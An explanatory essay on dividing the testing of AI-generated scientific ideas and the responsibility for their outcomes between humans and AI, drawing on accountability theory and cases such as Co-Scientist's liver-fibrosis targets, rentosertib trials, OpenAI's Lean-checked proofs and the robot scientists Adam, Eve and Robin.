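# Who tests AI-generated ideas and who answers for the outcomes: the division of labour between humans and AI

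## What is divided between humans and AI when an idea is tested and acted on?

Who does the work and who answers for the result are separate questions. When people work with AI systems, they do some steps themselves and leave others to software or machines, and somebody has to answer for the result. A common view treats these questions as one, holding that AI may supply ideas (for a drug, a material, a business plan) but humans must test them and bear responsibility for what follows.

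Suppose an AI system proposes a compound to treat a lung disease. A laboratory tests it on cells and animals, a company gives it to volunteers in a trial, and one of them suffers liver failure. This process involves five tasks: proposing the compound, designing the tests, carrying them out, interpreting the results and deciding to go ahead. A person or a machine can do each task, and it hardly matters which if the work is good. The trial also creates duties, and each duty belongs to somebody in particular. Someone should have checked for signs of liver damage, and someone now has to explain what happened, compensate the volunteer and accept blame.

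Delegating a task does not by itself transfer the duty attached to it. A hospital that sends its blood samples to an outside laboratory still owes its patients reliable results. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) defines automating a decision as delegating a function from a human, who is capable of accountability, to a form of information processing that a human designed. In one of its examples, a woman evaluates candidates with a tool in cases that do not suit it. Part of the responsibility shifts from her to her managers, because nobody trained her properly in the tool's limits and they pressed her to use it routinely. The definition cannot show that duties never pass to a machine, though, because it assumes that only humans are accountable.

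Duties also differ in how much of them a machine can take over. Software can check the trial data for warning signs, which leaves the company with the duty to make sure that a competent check took place. Software can also draft the explanation for the patient's family and transfer the compensation, though someone still has to provide the money. But accepting blame involves no separate task that software could do.

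### Four senses of "responsible"

A person, an animal or an object such as a loose roof tile is *causally responsible* for a harm if it helped cause it. *Moral responsibility* means being a fitting target of praise or blame, so objects never have it. *Accountability* means having to explain an outcome to others and face consequences for it, whether or not one is to blame. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept punishment for it.

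Causing damage, being to blame for it, being liable for it and having to account for it don't always fall to the same person. Suppose a bakery's delivery driver glances at her phone and dents a parked car. She caused the damage and is to blame for it. In many legal systems the bakery has to pay, even if it chose and trained her with care, because employers are liable for what employees do at work. The manager who runs the vans neither drove nor pays, but he has to explain to the owners why this is the third dented car since spring. If the driver had fainted without warning, she would still have caused the damage, but nobody could reasonably blame her.

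An AI system that proposed the harmful compound is causally responsible in the same sense as the roof tile, but whether it is responsible in the other three senses is disputed. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent, and sanction it. A regulator could obtain the drug-proposing system's logs. It could also question a language model, though the answers might not reflect what produced the proposal. It is much harder to say what would count as a sanction for such a system. Kun concludes that too much of today's AI fails these conditions, but looks for ways to make it more accountable. For some harms, there may be no human who meets the conditions for blame either, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

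### Three readings of "must"

The common view is that humans must both test the ideas that AI systems propose and bear responsibility for what follows. "Must" can mean that only humans are able to do these things, that humans ought to do them, or that only a human can count as doing them.

| Reading of "must" | Applied to testing | Applied to responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | No machine can test an idea well enough without a human | No machine has the capacities that answering for an outcome requires |
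| Ought | Humans should test, or approve the tests, even where a machine could manage alone | Laws and institutions should always make some human or human organisation answer |
| Counting | Whatever a machine does alone, it is not a scientific test | Nothing anyone does to a machine amounts to holding it responsible |

For testing, the ability reading is an empirical claim that may hold only for a time. Researchers could check it by giving the same ideas to a machine-run laboratory and a human-run one, then having a third party repeat the experiments to see which laboratory's conclusions hold up. The answer may differ from one science to the next, since success with yeast cultures would be little evidence of success in field ecology. For responsibility, researchers would first need an account of what a responsible agent must have, such as understanding, control over its conduct or something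 to lose, before they could assess whether a given system has it.

People may have reason to keep a task that a machine does better, either to preserve the skill or because the machine's rare errors are catastrophic. Machine skill alone therefore can't settle who ought to do the task. That also depends on how many errors human involvement catches and how much delay it adds. Who ought to be responsible for a harm depends on who is best placed to prevent it and who can pay for it.

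No experiment bears on the counting reading. A program might choose a better candidate than most citizens would, but it still could not cast a citizen's vote, because a vote is by definition the citizen's own act. Someone who reads "must" this way has to show that testing is more like voting than like weighing, which a scale does even when nobody is watching. The case is easier to make for roles that institutions define, such as authorship, where the rules can include a duty that only a person can take on.

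Writers can easily switch between these readings. If a writer first says that machines cannot do something and then, once machines do it, says that they should not, the writer has changed the claim, and the new claim needs its own argument.

### Who holds the view, and who expects half of it to lapse

Bashir Al-Hashimi, vice-president for research and innovation at King's College London, and Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, put the view to university readers in *Times Higher Education*. *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* (Al-Hashimi and Jennings, 2026) divides research into six stages, from choosing a problem to communicating results, and accepts that AI now influences all of them. They write that full automation of discovery may be possible in narrow cases but is "neither realistic nor desirable as a general model". They offer little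 evidence that it is unrealistic, which is a claim about what AI can do rather than what ought to happen. To the objection that statements about what AI cannot do soon go out of date, they reply that more powerful systems only increase the need for human responsibility. That may well be true, but it is a point about duties and doesn't answer the objection, which is about tasks. Their remark on authorship is closer to the counting reading. They argue that language models cannot be authors because authorship is inseparable from accountability and such models cannot "answer for consequences".

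The computer scientist Chenhao Tan argues in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025) that "science without human judgment is not science at all". He treats science as a problem of allocating scarce money, attention and laboratory time. Someone has to decide which ideas deserve these resources, and those decisions express human values. In his account, AI can take over production, while scientists select and evaluate. Even if AI became good at some of these choices, he argues, nobody could hold it accountable for them.

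The argument from values is a good reason to give humans a role in choosing questions. It is a weaker reason to give them a role in finding the answers, since whether a compound damages the liver does not depend on anyone's priorities. Tan argues separately for a human role in evaluation, on the grounds that scientists must take responsibility for what they publish and cannot shift it to the AI. This again establishes a duty, which a scientist might fulfil by commissioning a reliable machine check. The essay also introduces a platform that Tan and his colleagues built to help scientists select among ideas, so he has a stake in the division of labour he recommends.

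Eren and Perez (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argue in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that "at this time" AI must not replace human judgment in peer review, ethical evaluation and the validation of results, because current systems can be brittle, biased and opaque as tasks grow more complex. Their conclusion uses the words "never replaces", but in a sentence about the path forward "for now". The argument rests mostly on what AI can currently do, so it needs rechecking with each generation of systems. Their recommendation that papers list the tasks AI performed and name the humans who supervised them depends less on AI's abilities, because its purpose is to keep someone accountable. They also want independent bodies, comparable to ethics or biosafety committees, to review autonomous experiments before they go ahead.

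These writers leave it to humans to judge whether a test was a good one, what its result means and whether to rely on it. None insists that a person carry out the test by hand. Tan expects automation to handle execution, and Eren and Perez discuss laboratories where software already plans experiments and robots run them.

Ross King expects much of that judgment to pass to machines as well. He led the work on Adam, a robotic system that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in physical experiments. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he calls the current strengths of humans and machines "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries" and wants people to assign tasks by demonstrated competence, available information, risk and accountability. His scale of autonomy runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, humans set the question and the permitted actions, and software selects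 and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates its model. At level 5, no human intervenes in discovery. King compares this to chess, where a human partner once improved a program's play but could become useless or a hindrance as programs grew stronger. This is a forecast by someone who has spent his career building such machines, and he grants that no existing system matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

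King shares the common view that responsibility has to remain with humans and institutions, because an AI system cannot currently lose a job or a professional licence, go to prison or compensate anyone. He rejects the idea that the scientist who presses the final button answers for everything. In the drug case, the developer of the model may have known of a systematic flaw that the laboratory could not see, and the company may have ignored a clear warning. King thinks responsibility should depend on who controlled the action, who knew of the risk or had reason to foresee it, who could have prevented the harm, and who had formally assigned duties. He also wants each institution to draw up a "responsibility map" before it deploys an autonomous system, stating who may authorise each class of experiment, who can suspend the system, who verifies its conclusions and who is legally and ethically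 accountable. He limits his claim about AI to the present with the word "currently", and he describes human strengths, including accepting responsibility, as present tendencies.

### The maxim attributed to IBM

Writers on automation often quote a typed page that they attribute to IBM and date to 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable", and "therefore a computer must never make a management decision". The conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. A manager who lets software set prices still answers to her board, which can question her and dismiss her. A defender of the maxim can reply that it is unfair, and perhaps useless, to hold her accountable for decisions she could neither understand nor change. That is a reasonable objection, but it supports a narrower rule, against delegating decisions that no accountable person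 can understand or correct.

The attribution is weak. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) describes the page as a slide from an IBM presentation and cites a tweet as its source. Doug Bonderud's *AI decision-making* (2025), an article on IBM's own website, opens with the quotation and credits an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" without further reference. The image seems to have first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025). The user who posted it dated it to internal training in 1979 and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An archivist at the IBM Corporate Archives searched several times for the presentation and could not find it, but branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives, so the failed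 search is poor evidence of a forgery. The remaining evidence is a photograph and one person's account of it. The page may well be genuine, but IBM's later use of the quotation adds no independent support, and a training page would not show that the rule was company policy.

Related warnings are better documented. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) quotes a writer named Burck, who told companies in 1964 not to "abdicate responsibility to the neat, clean, consistent judgements of the machine". An IBM advertisement supplied the motto "Machines should work. People should think", which divides tasks between machines and people but does not specify who answers for them. *Motto Origin*, a mailing list post by mr_peter_morris (2025), traces the motto to about 1967 and to the minutes of a meeting in February 1968.

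Burck worried that people would give up a duty they still had. Nissenbaum developed a similar worry in 1996, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises. She identified four barriers to accountability in a computerised society: so many people contribute to a system that no one stands out as answerable, people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

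## Why does an AI-generated idea need testing, and what counts as a test?

A new claim about the world goes beyond what anyone has yet observed. Reading and reasoning can make it seem more or less likely, but they rarely settle whether it is true. This applies to a chemist's hunch as well as a language model's output. AI adds to the number of untested ideas and makes them look better, because a current model can write a fluent, well-referenced case even for a wrong hypothesis.

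### Plausibility, agreement with the literature, and confidence

Developers train many language models on human ratings of their answers, but this training is no substitute for a scientific test, as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Raters reward answers that look right to them, and they see only a small part of what a model can produce. Models trained this way still make confident false statements. On an open research question, the raters don't know the answer either, so their approval mostly measures how well an answer fits what they already believe.

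A system's stated confidence is useful if someone has compared it with outcomes. People can rely on a weather forecaster's "70 per cent" because it has rained on about 70 per cent of the days given that forecast. No such record exists for a new kind of hypothesis.

Agreement with the literature is better evidence, because it rules out ideas that contradict solid results. But many incompatible hypotheses fit the same published findings, and some of those findings are wrong. A model trained on the literature may have learned those mistakes too, in which case its agreement with the literature adds little evidence.

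Google's Co-Scientist is a system of several AI agents that proposes and checks hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), one agent generates ideas, another criticises them, and a third runs a tournament that compares ideas in simulated debates and adjusts their ratings, as in chess. Most of the computation goes into what the company calls verification, which largely means checking claims against papers and databases. This can show which ideas are worth testing in a laboratory, but not whether a drug works. Because every agent runs on the same model, Gemini, a mistaken assumption in that model could also go undetected in all the debates. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites findings that the quality of AI judges varies a lot from task to task, so researchers need to check them against human judgements.

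### Observing the world, and having a human do it

The demand that humans test AI's ideas contains two requirements. Someone or something must observe or measure what the claim is about, and a human must be the one who does it.

Human review and testing can each happen without the other. A reviewer who reads a research proposal and finds it convincing hasn't measured anything. But if a model predicts that a river will rise two metres overnight and an unattended gauge records a rise of twenty centimetres, the prediction was wrong, regardless of who reads the gauge.

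The weakness of plausibility supports only the first requirement. The second needs a separate reason, such as that a person would notice a broken gauge or see that an experiment measured something other than what was intended. Such reasons depend on how good the available people and machines are. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) compares AI research systems by whether the mechanism that judges their ideas is independent, reliable and grounded in the world. A human or a machine could meet all three conditions. Li also warns that passing a test supports only the claim that was tested. A good result in a cell assay supports a drug candidate under the conditions of that assay, but it does not show that the candidate is a treatment.

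### What one test can show

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. A laboratory puts them all through a test that passes 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Sixteen true hypotheses pass (80% of 20), and so do 49 false ones (5% of 980). Only about 25% of the 65 hypotheses that pass are true.

The laboratory now retests the 65 ideas that passed, using a second test of the same quality whose errors are independent of the first test's. On average, 12.8 true ideas and about 2.5 false ones pass, so about 84% of the ideas that pass are true.

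| Stage | True ideas left | False ideas left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| After a second, independent test | 12.8 | 2.45 | 84% |
| After a second test with exactly the same errors | 16 | 49 | 25% |

A true idea is 16 times as likely to pass a test as a false one (80% divided by 5%), so each independent test an idea passes multiplies the odds that it is true by 16. The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 16 to 49 after one pass, and reach 256 to 49 after two. But the two tests together also discard more than a third of the true ideas.

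The last row of the table shows what happens when both tests share an error. Suppose the laboratory measures scarring by how brightly a dye glows, and some compounds dim the dye without affecting the scar. A second laboratory that uses the same dye will pass the same useless compounds. If it repeats the first laboratory's result for every idea, its test adds nothing, and the share of surviving ideas that are true stays at 25%. Partial overlap also makes the second test much less useful. If the dye explains just half of the 49 false passes, those 24 or 25 ideas pass again, along with about one of the others, and only a third of the ideas that survive both tests are true.

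So a second opinion is worth little if it comes from the same model, or from another model that was trained on much the same text. Two human teams using the same flawed assay have the same problem. This calculation depends on whether the errors are independent, so having a human run one of the tests helps only if it makes the errors independent.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

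Experts who judge a written idea do so without measuring anything, and two Stanford studies show how wrong their judgements can be. In the first, specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, scored research ideas without knowing who had written them, and rated a language model's ideas above those of human experts. In the second, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry the ideas out.

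They recruited 43 researchers, let them choose topics, and randomly assigned each an idea on one of those topics. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated the other 24. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea and hand in their code and a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 specialists then reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

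| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. The reviewers' comments suggest that scores fell because reviewers could now see whether the ideas worked. Before the experiments, they had tended to write that an idea would be exciting if it worked. One AI-written method for making a model's replies more empathetic, for example, hardly improved on simply telling the model to be empathetic.

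Stricter reviewing after the experiments can't fully explain the drop, because the human ideas faced the same reviewers and their scores fell only a little. A more worrying possibility is that people put less work into the AI ideas, since they spent an average of 94 hours on them and 113 on the human ones. But reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, and the code equally good. The AI ideas were also less practical. Six called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but excluding those six did not change the result.

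All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI agent ran on a model that is now old, so scores for ideas from today's systems might not fall as far. The finding about the experts is more likely to hold. Their scores before the experiments mostly predicted the later scores poorly, and the AI ideas that had excited them most tended to score worse on excitement afterwards. The first study had plenty of human judgement but no experiments, and it gave a misleading picture of which ideas were better.

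In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), a team from Stanford, Google and other institutions, tested Co-Scientist's ideas on living tissue. They asked it how changes in the packaging and chemical marking of DNA contribute to liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term damage. It suggested blocking three targets: a family of enzymes called HDACs, an enzyme called DNMT1 and a protein called BRD4. Human experts selected these three from its top-ranked hypotheses, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the *Nature* paper on the system. For comparison, the Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz chose two other targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, after reviewing the literature.

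The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, small clumps of tissue containing several of the liver's cell types, which they grew from human stem cells. They had altered the stem cells so that any cell producing collagen, the main material of scars, would glow. They then added a protein that provokes scarring, together with one of the drugs, and used a microscope to track the strength of the glow, which measured scarring, and the number of cells, because a loss of cells showed that a drug was toxic.

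| Who chose the target | Target | Drugs tested | Result in the organoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | HDACs | Vorinostat | Blocked scarring |
| Co-Scientist | BRD4 | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three blocked scarring |
| Co-Scientist | DNMT1 | GSK3685032 | No benefit, and toxic to cells |
| Peltz | EZH2 | GSK126 | No benefit |
| Peltz | SMARCA2/4 | PFI-3 | No benefit |

The AI was therefore right about two of its three targets, and the expert about neither of two. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) counts one drug per target and so reports a comparison of three drugs for the AI's targets with two for the expert's, although the team tested five drugs for the AI's targets.

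The result is striking, but the contest was very small. If two of the five targets work, there is a 30% chance that both would be among the AI's three by luck alone. Peltz is also only one expert, and he was competing with a system whose suggestions other experts had sifted. His choice of EZH2 does show how little published evidence can guarantee, because drugs against it had reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment. But the organoid result may be the misleading one, and the drug might still work in a living liver.

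The team added each drug at the same time as the protein that provokes scarring, so the main result concerns preventing scars, but patients usually already have them. Google DeepMind's announcement also gives a figure of 91% for vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. This refers to changes in the structure of packaged DNA, which may help cause scarring, and does not mean that the drug removed 91% of the scarring.

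### Proof without experiment

A computer can in principle check a mathematical proof without a human checker, and no experiment is needed because whether a theorem follows from its axioms does not depend on measurement. A mathematician or an AI system can write the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language designed for this purpose, and the computer then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however persuasive the argument sounds.

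OpenAI used computer-checked proofs on a large scale in October 2026, when it released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of related results from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The release included versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

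Some errors came to light quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign, which invalidated a central argument and a construction that two further manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but thought that some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

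A successful Lean check verifies only what is written in the code. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and included a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code does not match the proof in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be correct, but the Lean check is not evidence that the written proof is sound. A Lean check also does not show that a result is new. When OpenAI released an earlier batch of results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

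Cornelio and colleagues doubt that this method can extend to the natural sciences in general, because those sciences have no agreed axioms and because translating an informal problem into a formal one can introduce errors. A more basic obstacle is that a proof about a drug would hold for the equations in a model of the liver, and someone or something would still have to measure whether real livers follow those equations.

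### Tests on people

In medicine, the last tests take place on patients. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. AI software at Insilico Medicine helped identify the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and design the molecule. Going from the target to a candidate ready for safety studies took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The paper also describes a first safety trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

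Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the next stage, a phase 2a trial in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes its design. Doctors gave 71 patients either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for up to 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested whether the drug was safe and tolerable. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

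That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reported that the investigators called for longer trials with larger, more varied groups of patients. The rare side effects included harm to the liver.

Nobody yet knows whether rentosertib works, but the phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced that the trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, with neither patients nor doctors knowing who receives which. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, and 47 centres in China are due to take part, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Insilico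 Medicine (2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

Such a trial needs humans as patients, but software could assign the treatments and analyse the measurements, and the trial would still be a test. Because the trial can injure patients, somebody also has to decide that the earlier evidence justifies the risk.

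### Testing as the bottleneck

Some researchers now argue that slow testing, rather than a shortage of ideas, holds science back. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright observes that AI can propose hypotheses far faster than before, but laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the same rate. He fears that plausible but untested results will overwhelm researchers. He is one of Cornelio's co-authors, so their two articles do not support the argument independently. However, Google DeepMind, which has an interest in promoting its hypothesis generator, describes the search for the right idea as a significant bottleneck.

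The two views can be reconciled, because better ideas relieve the bottleneck even though a larger number of ideas does not. If the laboratory can test only 200 of the 1,000 hypotheses in the earlier example and picks them at random, it will test about 4 true ones, of which about 3 will pass. Another 10,000 ideas of the same quality would not change this. But suppose the AI system can rank its ideas well enough to put half of the true ones among the first 200. The laboratory then tests 10 true ideas, of which 8 pass, and the share of passes that are true rises from 25% to about 46%. Plausibility and agreement with the literature are most useful for this ranking, since they can improve the order in which a laboratory tests ideas even when they prove nothing about any one of them.

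The limits on faster testing vary by field. In Si and colleagues' study, the limit was skilled labour. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours, and pay averaged about $2,660 per project at the study's rates, excluding computing and reviews. Software that carried out such projects reliably would remove much of that cost. In a laboratory, robots can speed up the handling of samples.

Neither would shorten the rentosertib trial by much, because it takes about a year to observe a year's decline in lung function. More money could pay for more trials at once, but each would still take as long as the disease takes to progress. Safety adds to the delay, since it would be reckless to give hundreds of patients a drug for a year before a few volunteers had taken it briefly.

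One way around this is to measure something quicker, as with the liver organoids, which gave readings within about three weeks of receiving a drug. But a quick substitute can be wrong about many drugs for the same reason, and repeating the measurement then repeats the error, as with the shared dye. Guan and colleagues blame the shortage of treatments for liver fibrosis largely on poor animal and laboratory models, and note that many drugs with promising early results later failed in trials. Si and colleagues suggest training models on the outcomes of past research to predict which ideas will work. These predictions could improve the ranking of ideas, but they would be least reliable for ideas unlike anything in the past, which are often the ones researchers most want to find.

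In mathematics, computer checks are fast, but the attention of people who understand the subject is scarce. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant and only one with a Lean check, and that he expects mathematicians to need time before they accept the results.

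## Can machines carry out the experiments themselves?

Machines can carry out some kinds of experiment themselves, and a robot was already doing so with yeast in the 2000s. How much work these machines leave to people is less obvious. Some writers call a system autonomous if it plans experiments that people then carry out by hand, while others use the word for robots that follow instructions people wrote. Finding out what a machine did requires going through the project step by step.

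### The closed loop, step by step

In a closed loop, the results of one experiment shape the next, and nobody has to step in between rounds. King counts a laboratory as self-driving only if it works this way. A robot that tests a fixed list of 10,000 compounds saves a lot of labour but doesn't qualify, because its results don't change what it tests next.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which gene allows yeast to make lysine, a protein building block that yeast needs to grow. One round of the loop has seven steps.

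| Step | What the software does | What hardware it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Uses stored knowledge about yeast to propose that gene X is responsible | A computer |
| Choice of experiment | Works out that yeast without gene X should grow badly unless its food contains lysine, and weighs the cost of testing this | A computer with a record of the strains and chemicals in stock |
| Translation into commands | Turns the plan into volumes, positions, temperatures and times, and checks that the equipment can manage them | Instruments that accept commands from other software |
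| Execution | Schedules the machines and detects faults such as a missing plate | A freezer, liquid handlers, incubators, and arms or tracks that carry plates between them |
| Measurement | Matches each reading to the right well and compares it with known standards | A sensor, such as a reader that measures how cloudy each well has become |
| Analysis | Discards failed wells, fits growth curves and judges whether the strains differ by more than chance | A computer |
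| Revision | Raises or lowers the probability that gene X is responsible and proposes what to try next | A computer |

Forming a hypothesis, choosing an experiment, analysing the results and revising the hypothesis take little more than a computer. Language models have made these steps easier to automate, since nobody has to write a special program for each new question. Translating the plan into instructions for machines, carrying it out and measuring the results depend on equipment, which is much less flexible. For example, a robot that fills thousands of wells a day can't dissect a mouse. A plan that seems sound on paper may also require more liquid than a well can hold, so the software has to catch such errors before the robots act on them.

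### Adam and Eve

King, whose group built Adam, describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by going round this loop. Adam went into service at the end of 2005, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, and looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes, which biologists knew yeast had but had not matched to genes. It combined a logical model of yeast's metabolism with a database of genes and enzymes, and searched yeast's DNA for sequences similar to genes with known functions. Each match suggested the hypothesis that a particular yeast gene encodes a particular enzyme.

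To test a hypothesis about a gene, Adam took yeast strains that lacked that gene, grew them on various nutrients and tracked how fast they multiplied. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains that Adam chose its experiments to keep down the total cost of finding the genes. The hardware included a freezer, three incubators, three liquid handlers and three robotic arms. With these, Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

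The robot scientist Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 new hypotheses, according to Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school. One example, from Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, is that three genes encode an enzyme that matters for making lysine. *The Automation of Science*, the researchers' paper on the project, reports that they then confirmed Adam's conclusions with their own experiments, done by hand.

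While the loop was running, people only maintained the equipment and refilled its supplies. Before that, according to a University of Cambridge article, Professor Oliver and his colleague Pir had helped build the model of yeast metabolism and had designed the basic experiment, including the nutrients and growth conditions. Afterwards they studied Adam's hypotheses to find out why human biologists had missed those genes. Adam chose which experiments to run, but only from a type that people had designed.

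Eve, the group's second robot, searched for drugs. It tested compounds from a library, repeated the promising tests, and learned which chemical structures tended to work to pick better compounds for the next cycle. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* reports that Eve found that TNP-470, an anticancer compound, strongly inhibits an enzyme in a malaria parasite. *Plasmodium dihydrofolate reductase is a second enzyme target for the antimalarial action* describes a later project on the same enzyme, in which an automated screen picked out triclosan, an antibacterial chemical. Eve confirmed the effect at a range of doses, and the researchers then checked it on agar plates. These tests used yeast that carried the parasite's enzyme, not the parasite itself.

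### Robin plans and people do the bench work

Adam needed a purpose-built model of yeast. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse in San Francisco, uses general language models and starts with only the name of a disease. *Nature* published the work in May 2026. An earlier version of the paper, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes in detail who did what.

Researchers asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten ways the disease might arise and ranked them. It then chose a treatment strategy, which was to help a layer of cells in the eye clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs that might do this, and a second language model ranked the drugs by comparing them in pairs.

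People then took over and chose the top five candidates. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells as the debris, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because the laboratory already had them. They grew the eye cells, added the drugs and beads, and used an instrument to measure how many beads the cells had swallowed. Then they uploaded the data for Robin's analysis agent, Finch.

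The laboratory compound Y-27632 increased the uptake of beads. Robin suggested measuring which genes it switched on, so the researchers ran that experiment too and matched the resulting sequences to the human genome. Finch then compared treated and untreated cells and found that ABCA1, a gene for a fat-removing pump, was three times as active in the treated cells. Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

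Finch and a human scientist analysed the same data and both found that ripasudil had increased the uptake, but Finch calculated a 7.5-fold increase and the human a 1.75-fold one. The human also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues say there was very little of it, so this step probably doesn't explain the difference. The experiment also doesn't show that ripasudil is stronger than Y-27632, because the team used ripasudil at five times the concentration. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need other doses.

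Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) overstated the AI's role when they wrote in their announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". People chose how many candidates to test, altered the assay and prepared the sequencing data. Robin produces only an outline of each experiment, so people also had to turn it into a working procedure, and Finch depended heavily on prompts that specialists had refined. The two accounts also differ on how many drugs the team tested in the first round, which the announcement gives as ten.

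Nevertheless, Robin chose the biological process to target, found the drugs and used the first results to suggest better ones. Rodriques and colleagues say that the *Nature* version adds tests on cells taken from human eyes, as well as a second possible treatment, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. None of this work involved patients, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Robin did not run a closed loop, because every round had to wait for people to do the bench work.

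### GPT-5 writes recipes for Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, came much closer to automating the full experimental loop. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues combined GPT-5 with Ginkgo's robots to make protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, in which the contents of broken-open bacteria, called the lysate, make a protein from a DNA template without living cells. The mixture also contains salts, sugars and other chemicals. The best amount of one can depend on the amounts of the others, so finding a good recipe takes many attempts.

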